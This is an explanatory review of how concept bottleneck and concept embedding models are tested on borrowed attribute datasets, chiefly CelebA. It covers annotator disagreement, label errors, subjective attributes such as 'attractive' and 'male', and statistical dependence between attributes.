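# Attribute annotations as concept labels: how overlap and subjectivity in CelebA and similar datasets affect the testing of concept models

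## How concept models work and which labelled datasets test them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. It first estimates which of a fixed list of human-readable concepts are present in an input, usually an image. These concepts might include a black wing, a smile or a bone spur in an x-ray. The model then predicts a class, such as a bird species or a grade of arthritis, from those estimates alone, which is why they are called the bottleneck. A person can read the estimates and correct any mistakes they notice, which an ordinary image classifier does not allow.

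Training and testing a CBM requires images labelled with the correct answer for every concept as well as for the class. These concept labels are expensive because every added concept requires another round of labelling. Researchers therefore often use datasets whose makers recorded properties of each image, called attributes, for some other purpose, and treat the attribute values as concept labels. CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, supplies 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "smiling", "wearing necktie" and "attractive". Some of the 40 are matters of taste, and some occur together so regularly that one nearly determines another. Both the subjectivity and the overlap affect what researchers can conclude from a good score on these labels.

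### From image to concepts to class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present name and notation in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though they traced the idea to work on faces and animals from 2009. A function g turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept. A second function f turns those numbers into the prediction, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In their medical application, x was a knee x-ray, g estimated ten clinical findings such as bone spurs, and f graded the severity of the arthritis.

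Ravens and crows are both black birds with black beaks, and *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses the pair to show how changing one concept, size, can change the predicted species. Suppose a model has three concepts: black feathers, black beak and large body. In this example, which uses invented numbers, g returns 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20 for a photograph of a distant raven. The function f computes 4 × (large body) − 2 and predicts "raven" when the result is positive. Here the result is 4 × 0.20 − 2 = −1.2, so the model predicts "crow". If a birder sees that the bird is large and replaces 0.20 with 1, f gives 4 × 1 − 2 = 2 and the prediction becomes "raven".

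That replacement, followed by recomputing the class, is an intervention. It changes only a number inside the model, and Koh and colleagues stress that a concept need not cause the class for the correction to help. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling will still do better with the right value for it. In most published tests, researchers simulate the birder by copying the concept label from the dataset into the model. The correction therefore uses the same label that trained g, and is wrong whenever that label is wrong.

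Papers on concept models mostly report two scores. Concept accuracy is the share of concept labels that g predicts correctly, and task accuracy is the share of inputs that the whole model classifies correctly. On photographs of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues reported concept errors of 3.1 to 3.4 percent. Task error was about 24 percent when they trained f separately, on either the true concept labels or the outputs of an already trained g. It fell to 19.9 percent when they trained f and g jointly, minimising the class error plus a small multiple of the concept error. This was close to the 17.5 percent error of a standard network with no concepts.

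Joint training helps because the class error also adjusts g, but this allows leakage, in which information about the class reaches the prediction through the concept layer without being part of what the concepts mean. In the example of the two birds, g might give "black feathers" 0.98 for every raven and 0.91 for every crow. Both values round to "yes" and both are correct, so concept accuracy is perfect. But f can now use the difference between 0.98 and 0.91 to identify the species, even though having black feathers does not distinguish ravens from crows.

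Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a suite of tests for concept models, measure this with a score that compares each predicted concept with its true label:

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; class) − I(true label; class)] / H(class))

H is the uncertainty about the class, and I (mutual information) is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the concept. In the bird example, the true label removes none of it because the label is "yes" for both species. The predicted number removes all of it, so the score is 1, the maximum. Alshami and colleagues note that researchers still judge most CBMs only by concept and task accuracy, and neither measure would reveal this problem.

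Leakage is most likely when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it does not contain all the information needed to determine the class. If "large body" is removed from the list, the two remaining concepts do not distinguish a raven from a crow. The model can guess, or it can learn during training to encode the species in the two remaining numbers. The birder cannot help either, because there is no longer a value for size to correct.

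Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the concept embedding model (CEM) for exactly this situation. Where a CBM has one number for a concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

and f works on all the mixtures placed end to end. With k concepts and vectors of length m, the bottleneck has k × m numbers instead of k. To intervene, a person sets p. In the paper's own example the model has p = 0.1 for a concept that is in fact present, so the mixture is nine-tenths "absent"; setting p to 1 replaces it with c⁺. During training the method also makes such corrections at random, so that f gets used to them.

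The extra room in a CEM's vectors raises task accuracy when concepts are missing, but it also lets other information through the bottleneck. Both vectors are computed from the image, so even after a correction, c⁺ can differ between large birds in ways unrelated to size. The same high task accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of reliance on the named concepts in a CEM than in a CBM whose f receives only yes-or-no values.

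### Three borrowed datasets

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built CelebA for *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, to train and test two neural networks that find faces in uncontrolled photographs and predict their attributes. With more than eight million attribute labels, it was 20 times larger than the largest public collection before it. The official page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each image with 40 binary attributes, and recommends the dataset for recognising, locating and editing faces.

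Liu and colleagues wrote only that the labelling was done "by a professional labeling company". *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) found no description of the procedure and no estimate of how consistent or accurate the values are. Outsiders can't tell what the annotators took "pointy nose" to mean, or whether one person or several looked at each face. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that remove concepts from image representations, points out that CelebA also has only attributes and no class to predict. Anyone who wants to test a concept model on it has to make up the classes first.

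*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs with 200 bird species as its classes. The team collected it for research on telling very similar categories apart and locating the parts of an object. They chose the vocabulary for its 312 binary attributes from an online tool for identifying birds, so the attributes at least resemble what a birder would use. The attributes fall into 28 groups (belly colour, for example, has 15 options). The annotators, however, were workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a single annotator labelled each image and gave every answer a certainty from 1, "not observable", to 4, "definitely".

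Wah and colleagues warned that attributes are more open to "annotation error and user subjectivity" than species names are, and suggested using them for research on how to combine several annotators' answers. Koh and colleagues treated the disagreement as a problem and replaced the individual answers with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. This turned instance-level labels, which an annotator gives to one image after looking at it, into class-level labels, which every image of a species shares, and it cut the number of attributes from 312 to 112. Another problem, which Caltech warns of on the dataset's page, is that the photographs overlap with ImageNet. Many vision networks are first trained on ImageNet, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

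The third dataset, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), comes from zero-shot learning, which means recognising a class without any training images of it. A system trained without images of zebras might still recognise one if it can detect stripes and hooves and has a table of which animals have them. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, assembled 37,322 images of 50 animals because the photographs in the original Animals with Attributes were not public. They kept the original table of 85 attributes for each animal. One of the early methods they review predicts attributes from the image and then the class from the attributes, which is close to a CBM. AwA2 is therefore closer than the other two datasets to having been made for this kind of model. But its attributes describe the species, and nobody recorded whether the stripes are visible in a given photograph.

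Studies of concept models tend to reuse the same setups for these datasets. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) uses 112 concepts and 200 classes for CUB, 85 concepts and 50 classes for AwA2, and six concepts and 256 classes for CelebA. The CUB setup comes from Koh and colleagues, and the CelebA setup comes from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who chose CUB because its concepts describe the class completely and CelebA because its concepts do not. If a CEM beats a CBM by more on CelebA than on CUB, the cause may be the missing concepts, the quality of the face labels, or both.

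*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept models published since 2020 and found that these three datasets were the most common. CUB appears in 72 of the papers (59 percent), AwA2 in 22 and CelebA in 21, followed by the skin-disease collection SkinCon in 15. The survey also checked the ten most common datasets for four faults. These include noisy labels, which reflect annotator error or uncertainty, and missing labels, which are values that nobody recorded, such as "not visible" in CUB. Another is the lack of a well-defined use, which means that correcting the dataset's concepts would serve no clear practical purpose.

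| Dataset | Papers (of 123) | Noisy labels | Missing labels | Subjective concepts | No well-defined use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | 22 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CelebA | 21 | yes | no | yes | yes |

The researchers who made these yes-or-no judgements were arguing for their own synthetic benchmarks, built from drawn robots and Sudoku boards. Some of the entries make CelebA look better than it is. CelebA has no missing labels because every face is marked yes or no for every attribute, even when the answer cannot be seen. When Wu and colleagues relabelled "mouth slightly open", they had to add a third value for cases such as a microphone in front of the lips.

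The last column is the hardest to dispute. All five medical datasets among the ten have a clear use, and the other five, including the three in the table, have none. A radiologist has a reason to correct a model's prediction of a bone spur, but it is hard to say who would correct "high cheekbones" to improve a prediction of attractiveness. An intervention result on CelebA therefore measures a change in a score and does not show whether the correction would help anyone.

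None of the four faults concerns how the concepts relate to one another. A dataset could have none of them and still contain two attributes that always occur together, and a model trained on it could detect only one and predict both.

### Objective, distinct and independent

Complaints about attribute labels often conflate three properties. The first is objectivity, which is a property of a single label. A label is objective if its definition is clear enough for competent annotators to agree, and if it refers to a fact about the image and not to the annotator's taste. "Eyeglasses" meets both conditions. When two annotators labelled the same 1,000 CelebA faces for Wu and colleagues, they disagreed on 3 faces for "eyeglasses" and 377 for "attractive". Agreement alone doesn't make a label objective, since two people can share a taste. Researchers in neighbouring fields have long treated some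 of CelebA's 40 attributes as more objective than others. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) places "attractive" and "big nose" at the subjective end and "black hair" nearer the objective one. *RA-ClipScore* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate image generators, keeps only 28 of the 40 as reasonably objective.

Two concepts are distinct if they differ in meaning and depend on different evidence in the image. "Wearing necktie" and "male" are distinct because the evidence for a necktie is a strip of cloth at the collar, and a person of either sex can wear one. "Goatee" and "no beard" are less distinct because both depend on the hair around the chin.

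Two concepts, A and B, are independent in a dataset if A is as common among images with B as it is among all images. A high percentage of overlap therefore means little unless it is compared with the overall rate. *SwordBench* lists, for each CelebA attribute, the other attribute that most often accompanies it in the 162,770 training images. The attribute that most often accompanies "narrow eyes" is "no beard", at 83.25 percent. Since 83.4 percent of all the faces have no beard, the two attributes are nearly independent.

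Of the training images with a necktie, 99.76 percent are labelled "male", compared with 41.9 percent of all training images. It follows from the published counts that about 17 percent of the male images show a necktie, but only about 29 of the 94,509 others do. An image not labelled "male" therefore almost certainly shows no necktie, while one labelled "male" may or may not show one. For "mustache", the share of males is even higher, at 99.96 percent.

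In CelebA, "necktie" and "male" are strongly dependent, although they are distinct in meaning and people can label both with little disagreement. "Narrow eyes" and "no beard" are also distinct in meaning and are nearly independent, but the two annotators disagreed about narrow eyes on 394 of 1,000 faces.

The difference affects how the data can be repaired. A clearer definition can make a label more objective, and merging two attributes can remove a pair that is not distinct, but dependence comes from the selection of photographs. Even if CelebA were relabelled perfectly, nearly all the neckties would still be on men. Men do wear most neckties, so this dependence is not a mistake in the ordinary sense, and Alshami and colleagues ask only that the concepts of a CBM be semantically distinct, not independent.

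Overlap between attributes becomes a problem when the dataset is used to find out what a model has detected. If neckties almost never appear without a male face, a model can use short hair or a heavy jaw as a proxy, meaning evidence that occurs together with the necktie, and predict the label without detecting the necktie itself. In a 2020 footnote to their definition of concept accuracy, Koh and colleagues warned that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score high on a skewed validation set.

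## Whether the face labels in CelebA are objective

If a label is objective, two careful people looking at the same face should agree on it. Wu and colleagues tested this for CelebA's 40 attributes. They had two annotators label the same faces, compared CelebA's own labels on duplicate photographs, and checked the labels of the most consistent attributes by hand. The results differ greatly between attributes, and some attributes that do well in the two-annotator test do badly in the hand check.

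### Two annotators and 1,000 faces

For the first experiment, Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from CelebA and cropped them to the face. Two annotators independently labeled each image for all 40 attributes. They agreed on at least 95 percent of the images for only 12 attributes: eyeglasses, hat, goatee, mouth slightly open, bald, mustache, male, necktie, no beard, gray hair, necklace and earrings. Agreement was between 85 and 95 percent for another eight attributes, and 85 percent or less for the remaining 20. High cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face had the most disagreements, with 512, 490 and 466, about as many as if both annotators had chosen each label by coin toss.

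At the top of the list, all three disagreements about eyeglasses concern people who had pushed their glasses up onto their heads, and most of the 14 about hats concern scarves, visors and other head coverings. The annotators saw the same objects but differed over what the word covers. Wu and colleagues expect that a detailed enough definition would reduce such cases, and they add that researchers in the field seem to have relied on informal definitions so far.

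The result for pointy nose may be worse than random. About 28 percent of the faces in CelebA's duplicate photographs have the label. Two people who each marked 28 percent of faces at random would disagree on about 400 of 1,000, but these two annotators disagreed on 490. One may have applied the label much more often than the other, but Wu and colleagues did not publish how often each answered yes. With only two annotators, we can't tell whether people in general would disagree this much about pointy noses or whether these two were unusually mismatched.

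*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a paper on image generators, misquotes these figures. It uses smiling, male and young as its test attributes and cites Wu and colleagues for a consistency above 95 percent on each. The actual figures are 97.7 percent for male, 85.9 percent for smiling and 83.1 percent for young.

### Agreement beyond chance

The second experiment tests CelebA's own labels. The same photograph often circulates online in several edited versions, so a dataset gathered from the web can contain more than one of them. Wu and colleagues used a face-recognition network to find very similar images of the same person, then checked the pairs by eye and discarded those that came from different shots. This left 5,068 pairs from 3,094 people. Both images in a pair show the same face, so their labels should match, but every attribute had contradictory labels on some pairs, from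 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose.

These counts are hard to compare because some attributes are much rarer than others. Suppose that one face in ten has an attribute and that someone assigns the label at random at that rate. The two labels of a pair will still agree 82 percent of the time, because both are "no" in 81 percent of cases and both are "yes" in 1 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the number of differing pairs by the number that random labels would produce:

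inconsistency = differing pairs / (2p(1 − p) × all pairs)

Here p is the share of images with the value "true". A result of 0 means perfect consistency, and 1 means the labels are no better than random.

For pointy nose, 2,798 of the 10,136 images are positive, so p is 0.276. Random labels would differ on 2 × 0.276 × 0.724 = 0.400 of the pairs, or about 2,026. The actual labels differ on 860, and 860 / 2,026 = 0.425. (The paper describes the denominator as the number of pairs expected to agree, but its published values can be reproduced only with the number expected to disagree.) Subtracting 0.425 from 1 gives 0.575, the agreement beyond chance, which statisticians call Scott's pi.

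The same correction is useful for the first experiment. The two annotators disagreed about double chins on only 58 of 1,000 faces, so their raw agreement was 94.2 percent, just short of the top group. But CelebA marks a double chin on only 6.8 percent of the duplicate faces. If each annotator marked 68 of the 1,000 faces at random, they would agree on 87 percent and disagree on about 127 faces. Dividing the actual disagreements by the number expected by chance gives 58 / 127 = 0.46, so the agreement beyond chance is a modest 0.54. At that rate of marking, both annotators would have seen a double chin on 39 faces and each would have seen one on 29 others, so each would have confirmed only 57 percent of the double chins the other saw.

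Rarity also distorts the ranking of attributes by raw agreement, which is 98.2 percent for bald and 85.9 percent for smiling. About half of CelebA's faces are smiling, while 3 percent are bald. If the annotators applied each label about as often as CelebA does, the ratio of their disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance is 0.31 for bald and 0.28 for smiling, which makes smiling slightly more reliable. A threshold of 95 percent raw agreement therefore favours rare attributes.

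Some attributes are labelled much more consistently across duplicate images than between the two annotators. For high cheekbones, the annotators agreed no better than chance, yet CelebA's labels differ on only 343 duplicate pairs, an inconsistency of 0.136. For "attractive", the inconsistency is about 0.76 between the annotators and 0.193 on the duplicates. The annotator experiment compares two people, while the duplicate experiment compares the labelling company with itself, and the same employee may have labelled both copies. Whoever labelled the cheekbones judged them fairly consistently, but not necessarily by bone structure. In CelebA the label often appears with "smiling", and a smile lifts the cheeks.

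Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, had already looked for contradictions across each person's photographs. They scored inconsistency from 0, when all of a person's photographs have the same label for an attribute, to 100, when half are labelled "true" and half "false". Among the 1,000 people in CelebA's test set, they found inconsistent labels for arched eyebrows, pointy nose and oval face. This is weaker evidence than the duplicates, since a nose can look pointed from one angle and not from another. But it suggests that the labels describe how a face looks in one picture more than the face itself.

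### Errors among the most consistent attributes

The third experiment covers only the 12 attributes on which the annotators had agreed at least 95 percent of the time. For each attribute, Wu and colleagues took at least 500 images with the value "true" and 500 with the value "false". Two people labelled them independently and then reconsidered every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The table shows the resulting error rates beside the results of the other two experiments.

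| Attribute | Annotators disagree (of 1,000) | Inconsistency on duplicates | Wrong among "true" | Wrong among "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 16 | 0.130 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing necklace | 49 | 0.233 | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 18 | 0.084 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Wearing necktie | 27 | 0.152 | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| Gray hair | 37 | 0.096 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Wearing earrings | 50 | 0.204 | 17.0% | 8.1% |
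| Mustache | 22 | 0.147 | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Wearing hat | 14 | 0.045 | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Male | 23 | 0.005 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 0.022 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 0.070 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 34 | 0.077 | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two error rates for "mouth slightly open", giving about 20 percent for "true" and 2 percent for "false"; the table gives them correctly. When Wu and colleagues later corrected this attribute across the dataset, the share of mouths labelled open rose from 48 to 63 percent. It would have fallen if most of the errors had been closed mouths labelled open.

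More than half of the CelebA faces labeled as having a goatee do not have one by the auditors' standard, although two people given the same faces disagreed on only 16 in 1,000. The overall error rate for the attribute is still below 5 percent because only about 6 percent of faces have the label.

Carelessness can't explain most of these errors. Careless mistakes would rarely recur on a second copy of the same photograph, but about 88 percent of the positive goatee labels in the duplicate pairs do. The company's staff probably had a broader idea of a goatee than the auditors did. Wu and colleagues suspect that short facial hair is the difficulty, which would also explain the many beard labels on faces that the auditors considered clean-shaven.

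Wu and colleagues offer another explanation for necklaces and neckties. The auditors judged the cropped face, while the company may have worked from the whole photograph, where a necklace can be visible even if the crop cuts it out. The label is then wrong only for a model that receives the crop. Wu and colleagues call their account of the causes speculative, because nobody outside the company knows how it assigned the values.

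An earlier check in *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) gave quite different results. Three people judged 50 positive and 50 negative CelebA images for each attribute, and the original labels matched their judgement 85 percent of the time overall. For goatee, the judges rejected only 6 percent of the positive labels. For mouth slightly open, they rejected 12 percent of the positive labels and 8 percent of the negative ones, so errors were more common among the positive labels, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

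Samples of 50 are too small to draw much from the second difference, but chance does not explain the gap between 57 and 6 percent. The two teams probably defined "goatee" differently. Terhörst and colleagues warn that their figures reflect the opinions of three evaluators and should serve only as indicators. The same applies to the figures of Wu and colleagues, despite their larger samples, because any error rate for "goatee" depends on how the term is defined.

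Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimate that a third or more of CelebA images have at least one wrong label. The table suggests a similar or higher figure. Weighting each error rate by how common that value is among the duplicates gives about 0.7 wrong labels per image for these 12 attributes alone, or about 0.4 without the four attributes for things people wear. An image can have several errors, so these averages don't give the share of images with a wrong label. Lingenfelter and colleagues also argue that image classifiers do badly on many attributes because the labels are poor, and that the attributes are not especially hard to predict.

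### Mistakes, vague words and judgements

A count of errors or disagreements combines problems that need different remedies. Some labels are plain mistakes. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) describes an automatic method that ranks labels by how likely they are to be wrong. The most suspicious labels it found in CelebA included contradictory values for hats, beards and eyeglasses. Marking a bareheaded person as wearing a hat is a mistake about a clear fact, and a second look is enough to correct it.

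Looking at an image again doesn't settle its label when the attribute itself is vague. Before relabelling "mouth slightly open", Wu and colleagues had to decide how to label a person with a straw or a cigarette between otherwise closed lips. They counted the mouth as open. They could reasonably have decided the opposite, but any written rule would let two annotators give the same answer. "Bald" needs a similar rule for thinning hair, and "wearing hat" needs one for scarves.

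Pale skin is an extreme case. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) used LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, to label each attribute as present or absent in 1,000 CelebA photographs. For pale skin, its label matched the original on only 226 of them. Two human reviewers then looked at the other 774 and agreed with the model on 406 and with the original label on 368. The lightness of skin in a photograph can be measured, but nobody had decided how light it must be to count as pale.

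High cheekbones and oval faces probably belong in the same category as pale skin. One could measure a face's length and width and choose a ratio at which "oval" begins. The choice would be arbitrary, but the label would then describe the face. So the attributes with the worst agreement may be vague without being matters of taste.

"Attractive" is different because it has no such rule. A researcher could define an attractive face as one that most people in some group find attractive, and could measure this quite precisely, but the label would then be a fact about the group. The number of disagreements doesn't show this difference, since the two annotators disagreed less often about attractiveness than about high cheekbones.

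In the check by Terhörst and colleagues, the three evaluators' judgments of attractiveness matched CelebA's label on 81 percent of the images. The team also trained a network on the CelebA labels, applied it to a larger face collection and left the label blank wherever the network's confidence was low. Once these uncertain cases were excluded, the evaluators agreed with all 100 of the "attractive" labels they checked, half positive and half negative, though the labels still recorded a preference.

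### What "attractive" records

In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) examined whose preference the "attractive" label reflects, or at least what it favours. Using all 202,599 images, they grouped the other 39 attributes into seven bundles according to how often they occur together. One bundle includes makeup, lipstick, smiling, wavy hair and "young". Another contains facial hair, gray hair, baldness, a double chin, eyeglasses, a necktie and "male" itself. They assigned each image to the bundle for which it had the largest share of the attributes. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of the label "attractive" from the bundle, the value of "male" and the combination of the two.

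Among faces in the youthful bundle, the estimated probability of being labelled attractive is 0.747 for women ("male = false") and 0.284 for men ("male = true"). In the bundle with gray hair and facial hair, it is 0.059 for women and 0.099 for men. This is the only bundle in which women are not labelled attractive more often than men. The odds of being labelled attractive (the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no) are about 0.02 times as high in the second bundle as in the first for women, and 0.28 times as high for men.

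The size of this gap is uncertain because very few women fall into the second bundle. The ratio between the two multipliers is about 13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 28. When Park and He repeated the grouping without "male", the pattern remained, but only 255 of the 21,030 images in the corresponding bundle were of women. Those women may also differ from the men in the same bundle in ways that the regression does not account for. Park and He therefore present the result as consistent with a double standard in the labels and make no claim about what any annotator intended.

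Other differences do not depend on this small group. The bundle of brown hair and bangs has lower odds of "attractive" than the youthful bundle among women, but higher odds among men. When Park and He trained separate models to predict the label for women and for men, smiling and an oval face generally raised the prediction for women and lowered it for men. The "attractive" label in effect reflects different preferences for women and for men.

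The label is nonetheless quite predictable. A model given only the other 39 labels, and no photograph, predicted "attractive" correctly for 79 percent of 40,520 test images, about half of which were labelled attractive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained two image classifiers on CelebA, which reached 80.3 and 81.3 percent for "attractive" on the validation images. The two sets of images were different, but access to the photographs seems to have improved accuracy very little. A concept model with 80 percent concept accuracy on this attribute has learned which faces the labelling company's staff tended to call attractive, and there is no further fact about attractiveness to check it against.

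### What "male" refers to

"Male" seems to avoid these problems. It is the most consistent attribute on the duplicates, with 12 contradictory pairs out of 5,068. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about it on 23 faces in 1,000, and Terhörst and colleagues' three evaluators agreed with all 100 labels they checked.

It is less clear what the annotators took "Male" to mean. The word might refer to a person's sex, to the gender the person identifies with, or to how the person looks to a stranger. These presumably coincide for most people in the dataset, so two annotators can give the same answer without either having chosen a meaning. When they differ, a photograph shows only appearance. Park and He therefore interpret the two values as categories that someone else assigned based on looks. They also note that CelebA has no category for non-binary people.

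Wu and colleagues audited the labels and judged 4.2 percent of the "true" ones wrong, but the auditors, too, had only a cropped face to go on. Their audit therefore shows only that two other people got a different impression. That is a good reason to change a label if "male" means "looks male to most people", but not enough if it means anything else.

This matters for interventions because the person correcting a concept must know its correct value. For "eyeglasses", they can find it by looking at the photograph. For "male", looking at the photograph is enough under only one of the three meanings, and the dataset does not specify which meaning a model trained on it should use. Near-perfect consistency shows that annotators agree, but not that the label refers to a fact about the image.

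### Three ways to sort the attributes

Several teams have tried to separate the objective attributes from the others, using different criteria. Wu and colleagues sorted the attributes by the raw agreement between their two annotators. Lu and Zhong started from that grouping but sorted by meaning. They call 16 attributes objective because these rest on clear traits, 14 semi-subjective because observers may interpret them differently, and 10 subjective because they depend on personal judgement.

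Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes by how a trained classifier scores the faces. The classifier gives each face a score, and its output changes from no to yes when the score crosses a boundary. They call an attribute spectrum-based if many faces lie close to the boundary, and non-spectrum-based if the faces fall into two well-separated groups. They left out a few attributes, such as necklaces and neckties, that cropping the images could cut off.

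All three methods place "eyeglasses" at the objective end and "attractive" and "oval face" at the subjective end. The table lists some attributes on which the methods conflict.

| Attribute | Agreement of two annotators | Sorted by meaning | Sorted by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | 98.3% | semi-subjective | spectrum |
| No beard | 96.6% | objective | spectrum |
| Gray hair | 96.3% | semi-subjective | non-spectrum |
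| Smiling | 85.9% | objective | spectrum |
| Bangs | 85.0% | objective | non-spectrum |
| Pale skin | 76.3% | semi-subjective | non-spectrum |

Zhang and colleagues discuss most of these conflicts. They point out that "no beard" and "mouth slightly open" had large error rates in Wu and colleagues' audit despite high agreement between annotators, and they take this as support for calling the two attributes subjective. But a high error rate in the existing labels does not make an attribute subjective. People can tell whether a mouth is open, even though many of CelebA's labels for it are wrong. A classifier trained on those labels will make uncertain predictions near the boundary.

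Like the 95 percent threshold, their method seems to make rare attributes look more objective. Of the 14 attributes they list as non-spectrum-based, all except "male" appear on fewer than 16 percent of the duplicate faces. When an attribute is rare, most faces are far from the boundary on the "no" side, and few can be near it. That may be why pale skin, which appears on about 5 percent of the faces, looked like a clear yes-or-no attribute. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a different type of classifier, five o'clock shadow, bangs and blond hair moved to the spectrum-based group. These are the most common of the 14 attributes after "male".

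The overall match between this sorting and the annotators' agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues chose their cut-off to fit the results of Wu and colleagues. Lu and Zhong write that the choice of grouping does not affect their conclusions about how well a model can replace human annotators. The choice matters more to anyone selecting trustworthy concept labels.

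Only six attributes are at the objective end of all three sortings: bald, eyeglasses, goatee, male, mustache and wearing hat. According to Wu and colleagues' audit, 43 percent of the positive labels for bald and 57 percent of those for goatee are wrong, and it is unclear what "male" refers to. Excluding these three attributes leaves eyeglasses, mustache and wearing hat.

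## How the face labels overlap

Many of CelebA's 40 attributes overlap, even ones that people can label with little disagreement, such as mustaches. There are at least four reasons for this. A face with a goatee can't have "no beard", because a goatee is a beard. Smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth all show in the same part of the face. Lipstick is part of what people mean by heavy makeup. A mustache and the label "male" have separate meanings but occur together in photographs of celebrities, so almost every CelebA face with a mustache is also labeled "male".

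### Three measures of dependence

The counts and percentages in the appendix of *SwordBench* yield this table for mustaches and "male" (rounding may shift a cell by an image):

| | Male | Not male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustache | 6,639 | 3 | 6,642 |
| No mustache | 61,622 | 94,506 | 156,128 |
| Total | 68,261 | 94,509 | 162,770 |

Of the 6,642 images labeled "mustache," 6,639 are also labeled "male," so the conditional probability of "male" given "mustache" is 99.95 percent. The conditional probability of "mustache" given "male" is only 9.7 percent, because 68,261 images are labeled "male."

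Correlation treats both directions alike. For a two-by-two table with cells a and b in the top row and c and d below them, it is

r = (ad − bc) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the attributes are independent. Here 99.96 percent of the images labeled as having a mustache are also labeled male, yet r is only 0.24. Even without the three exceptions, r would still round to 0.24, because a correlation of 1 requires the two attributes to appear in exactly the same images, and most men in CelebA have no mustache.

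Mutual information measures how much knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about the other. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the standard formula, a sum over the four cells:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

With logarithms to base 2, the table gives mutual information of 0.053 bits between "male" and "mustache". The uncertainty about "mustache" is only 0.246 bits, since 96 percent of the faces have none, so knowing "male" removes about a fifth of it. The uncertainty about "male" is 0.981 bits, and knowing "mustache" removes only about a twentieth of it, because few faces have a mustache, even though nearly all of those that do are labeled male.

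Other pairs besides narrow eyes and "no beard" have a high conditional probability more because one attribute is common than because the two are really linked. *SwordBench* calls an attribute's most frequent companion its "confounding concept". Only three attributes ever fill this role: "no beard" for 22 attributes, "male" for 11 and "young" for seven. "No beard" and "young" are also the two most common attributes in the dataset, at 83.4 and 77.9 percent of the training images, so they would be the most frequent companions of many attributes even if all the attributes were independent.

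For six attributes, the supposed confounder is less common among faces with the attribute than among all faces. "Young" ranks first for "male", but only 63.3 percent of faces labelled male are also labelled young, well below the overall rate. The ranking can also miss a strong link. For heavy makeup, it lists "no beard", at 99.91 percent, but not lipstick.

### Labels that exclude one another

CelebA labels each attribute yes or no separately, so the format allows contradictory labels. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier classifiers could label the same face as having both a goatee and no beard.

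The annotators' labels contain contradictions too. *LogicNet* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for training consistent classifiers, counted 235 CelebA images with both "mustache" and "no beard", 1,503 with both "bald" and "receding hairline", and 139 that have a beard but are not labelled male. It gave no count for images with both "goatee" and "no beard". *Beyond Identity* (2020), a study of what face-recognition systems store, found that these two labels correlate negatively, as they should, but the correlation doesn't show how many images have both.

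Of the 8,417 CelebA images labelled as having a mustache, only 235 are also labelled "no beard". If the two labels were unrelated, about 7,000 would be. The labelling company's staff evidently counted a mustache as a kind of beard, although many people would say that a man with only a mustache has no beard. The 235 exceptions are probably mistakes or disagreements about that rule.

"Bald" and "receding hairline" show the opposite pattern. About a third of the 4,547 bald images also have a receding hairline, roughly four times as many as expected by chance. The staff can't have thought that one excluded the other, and may have seen both as signs of hair loss. The rule in *LogicNet* forbids the combination, presumably because a bald head has no hairline left to recede. A bearded face without the label "male" also breaks a rule, but it is unusual rather than contradictory. Wu and colleagues'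 "strong" rules cover combinations that are "impossible in most cases", which is a looser standard than logical impossibility.

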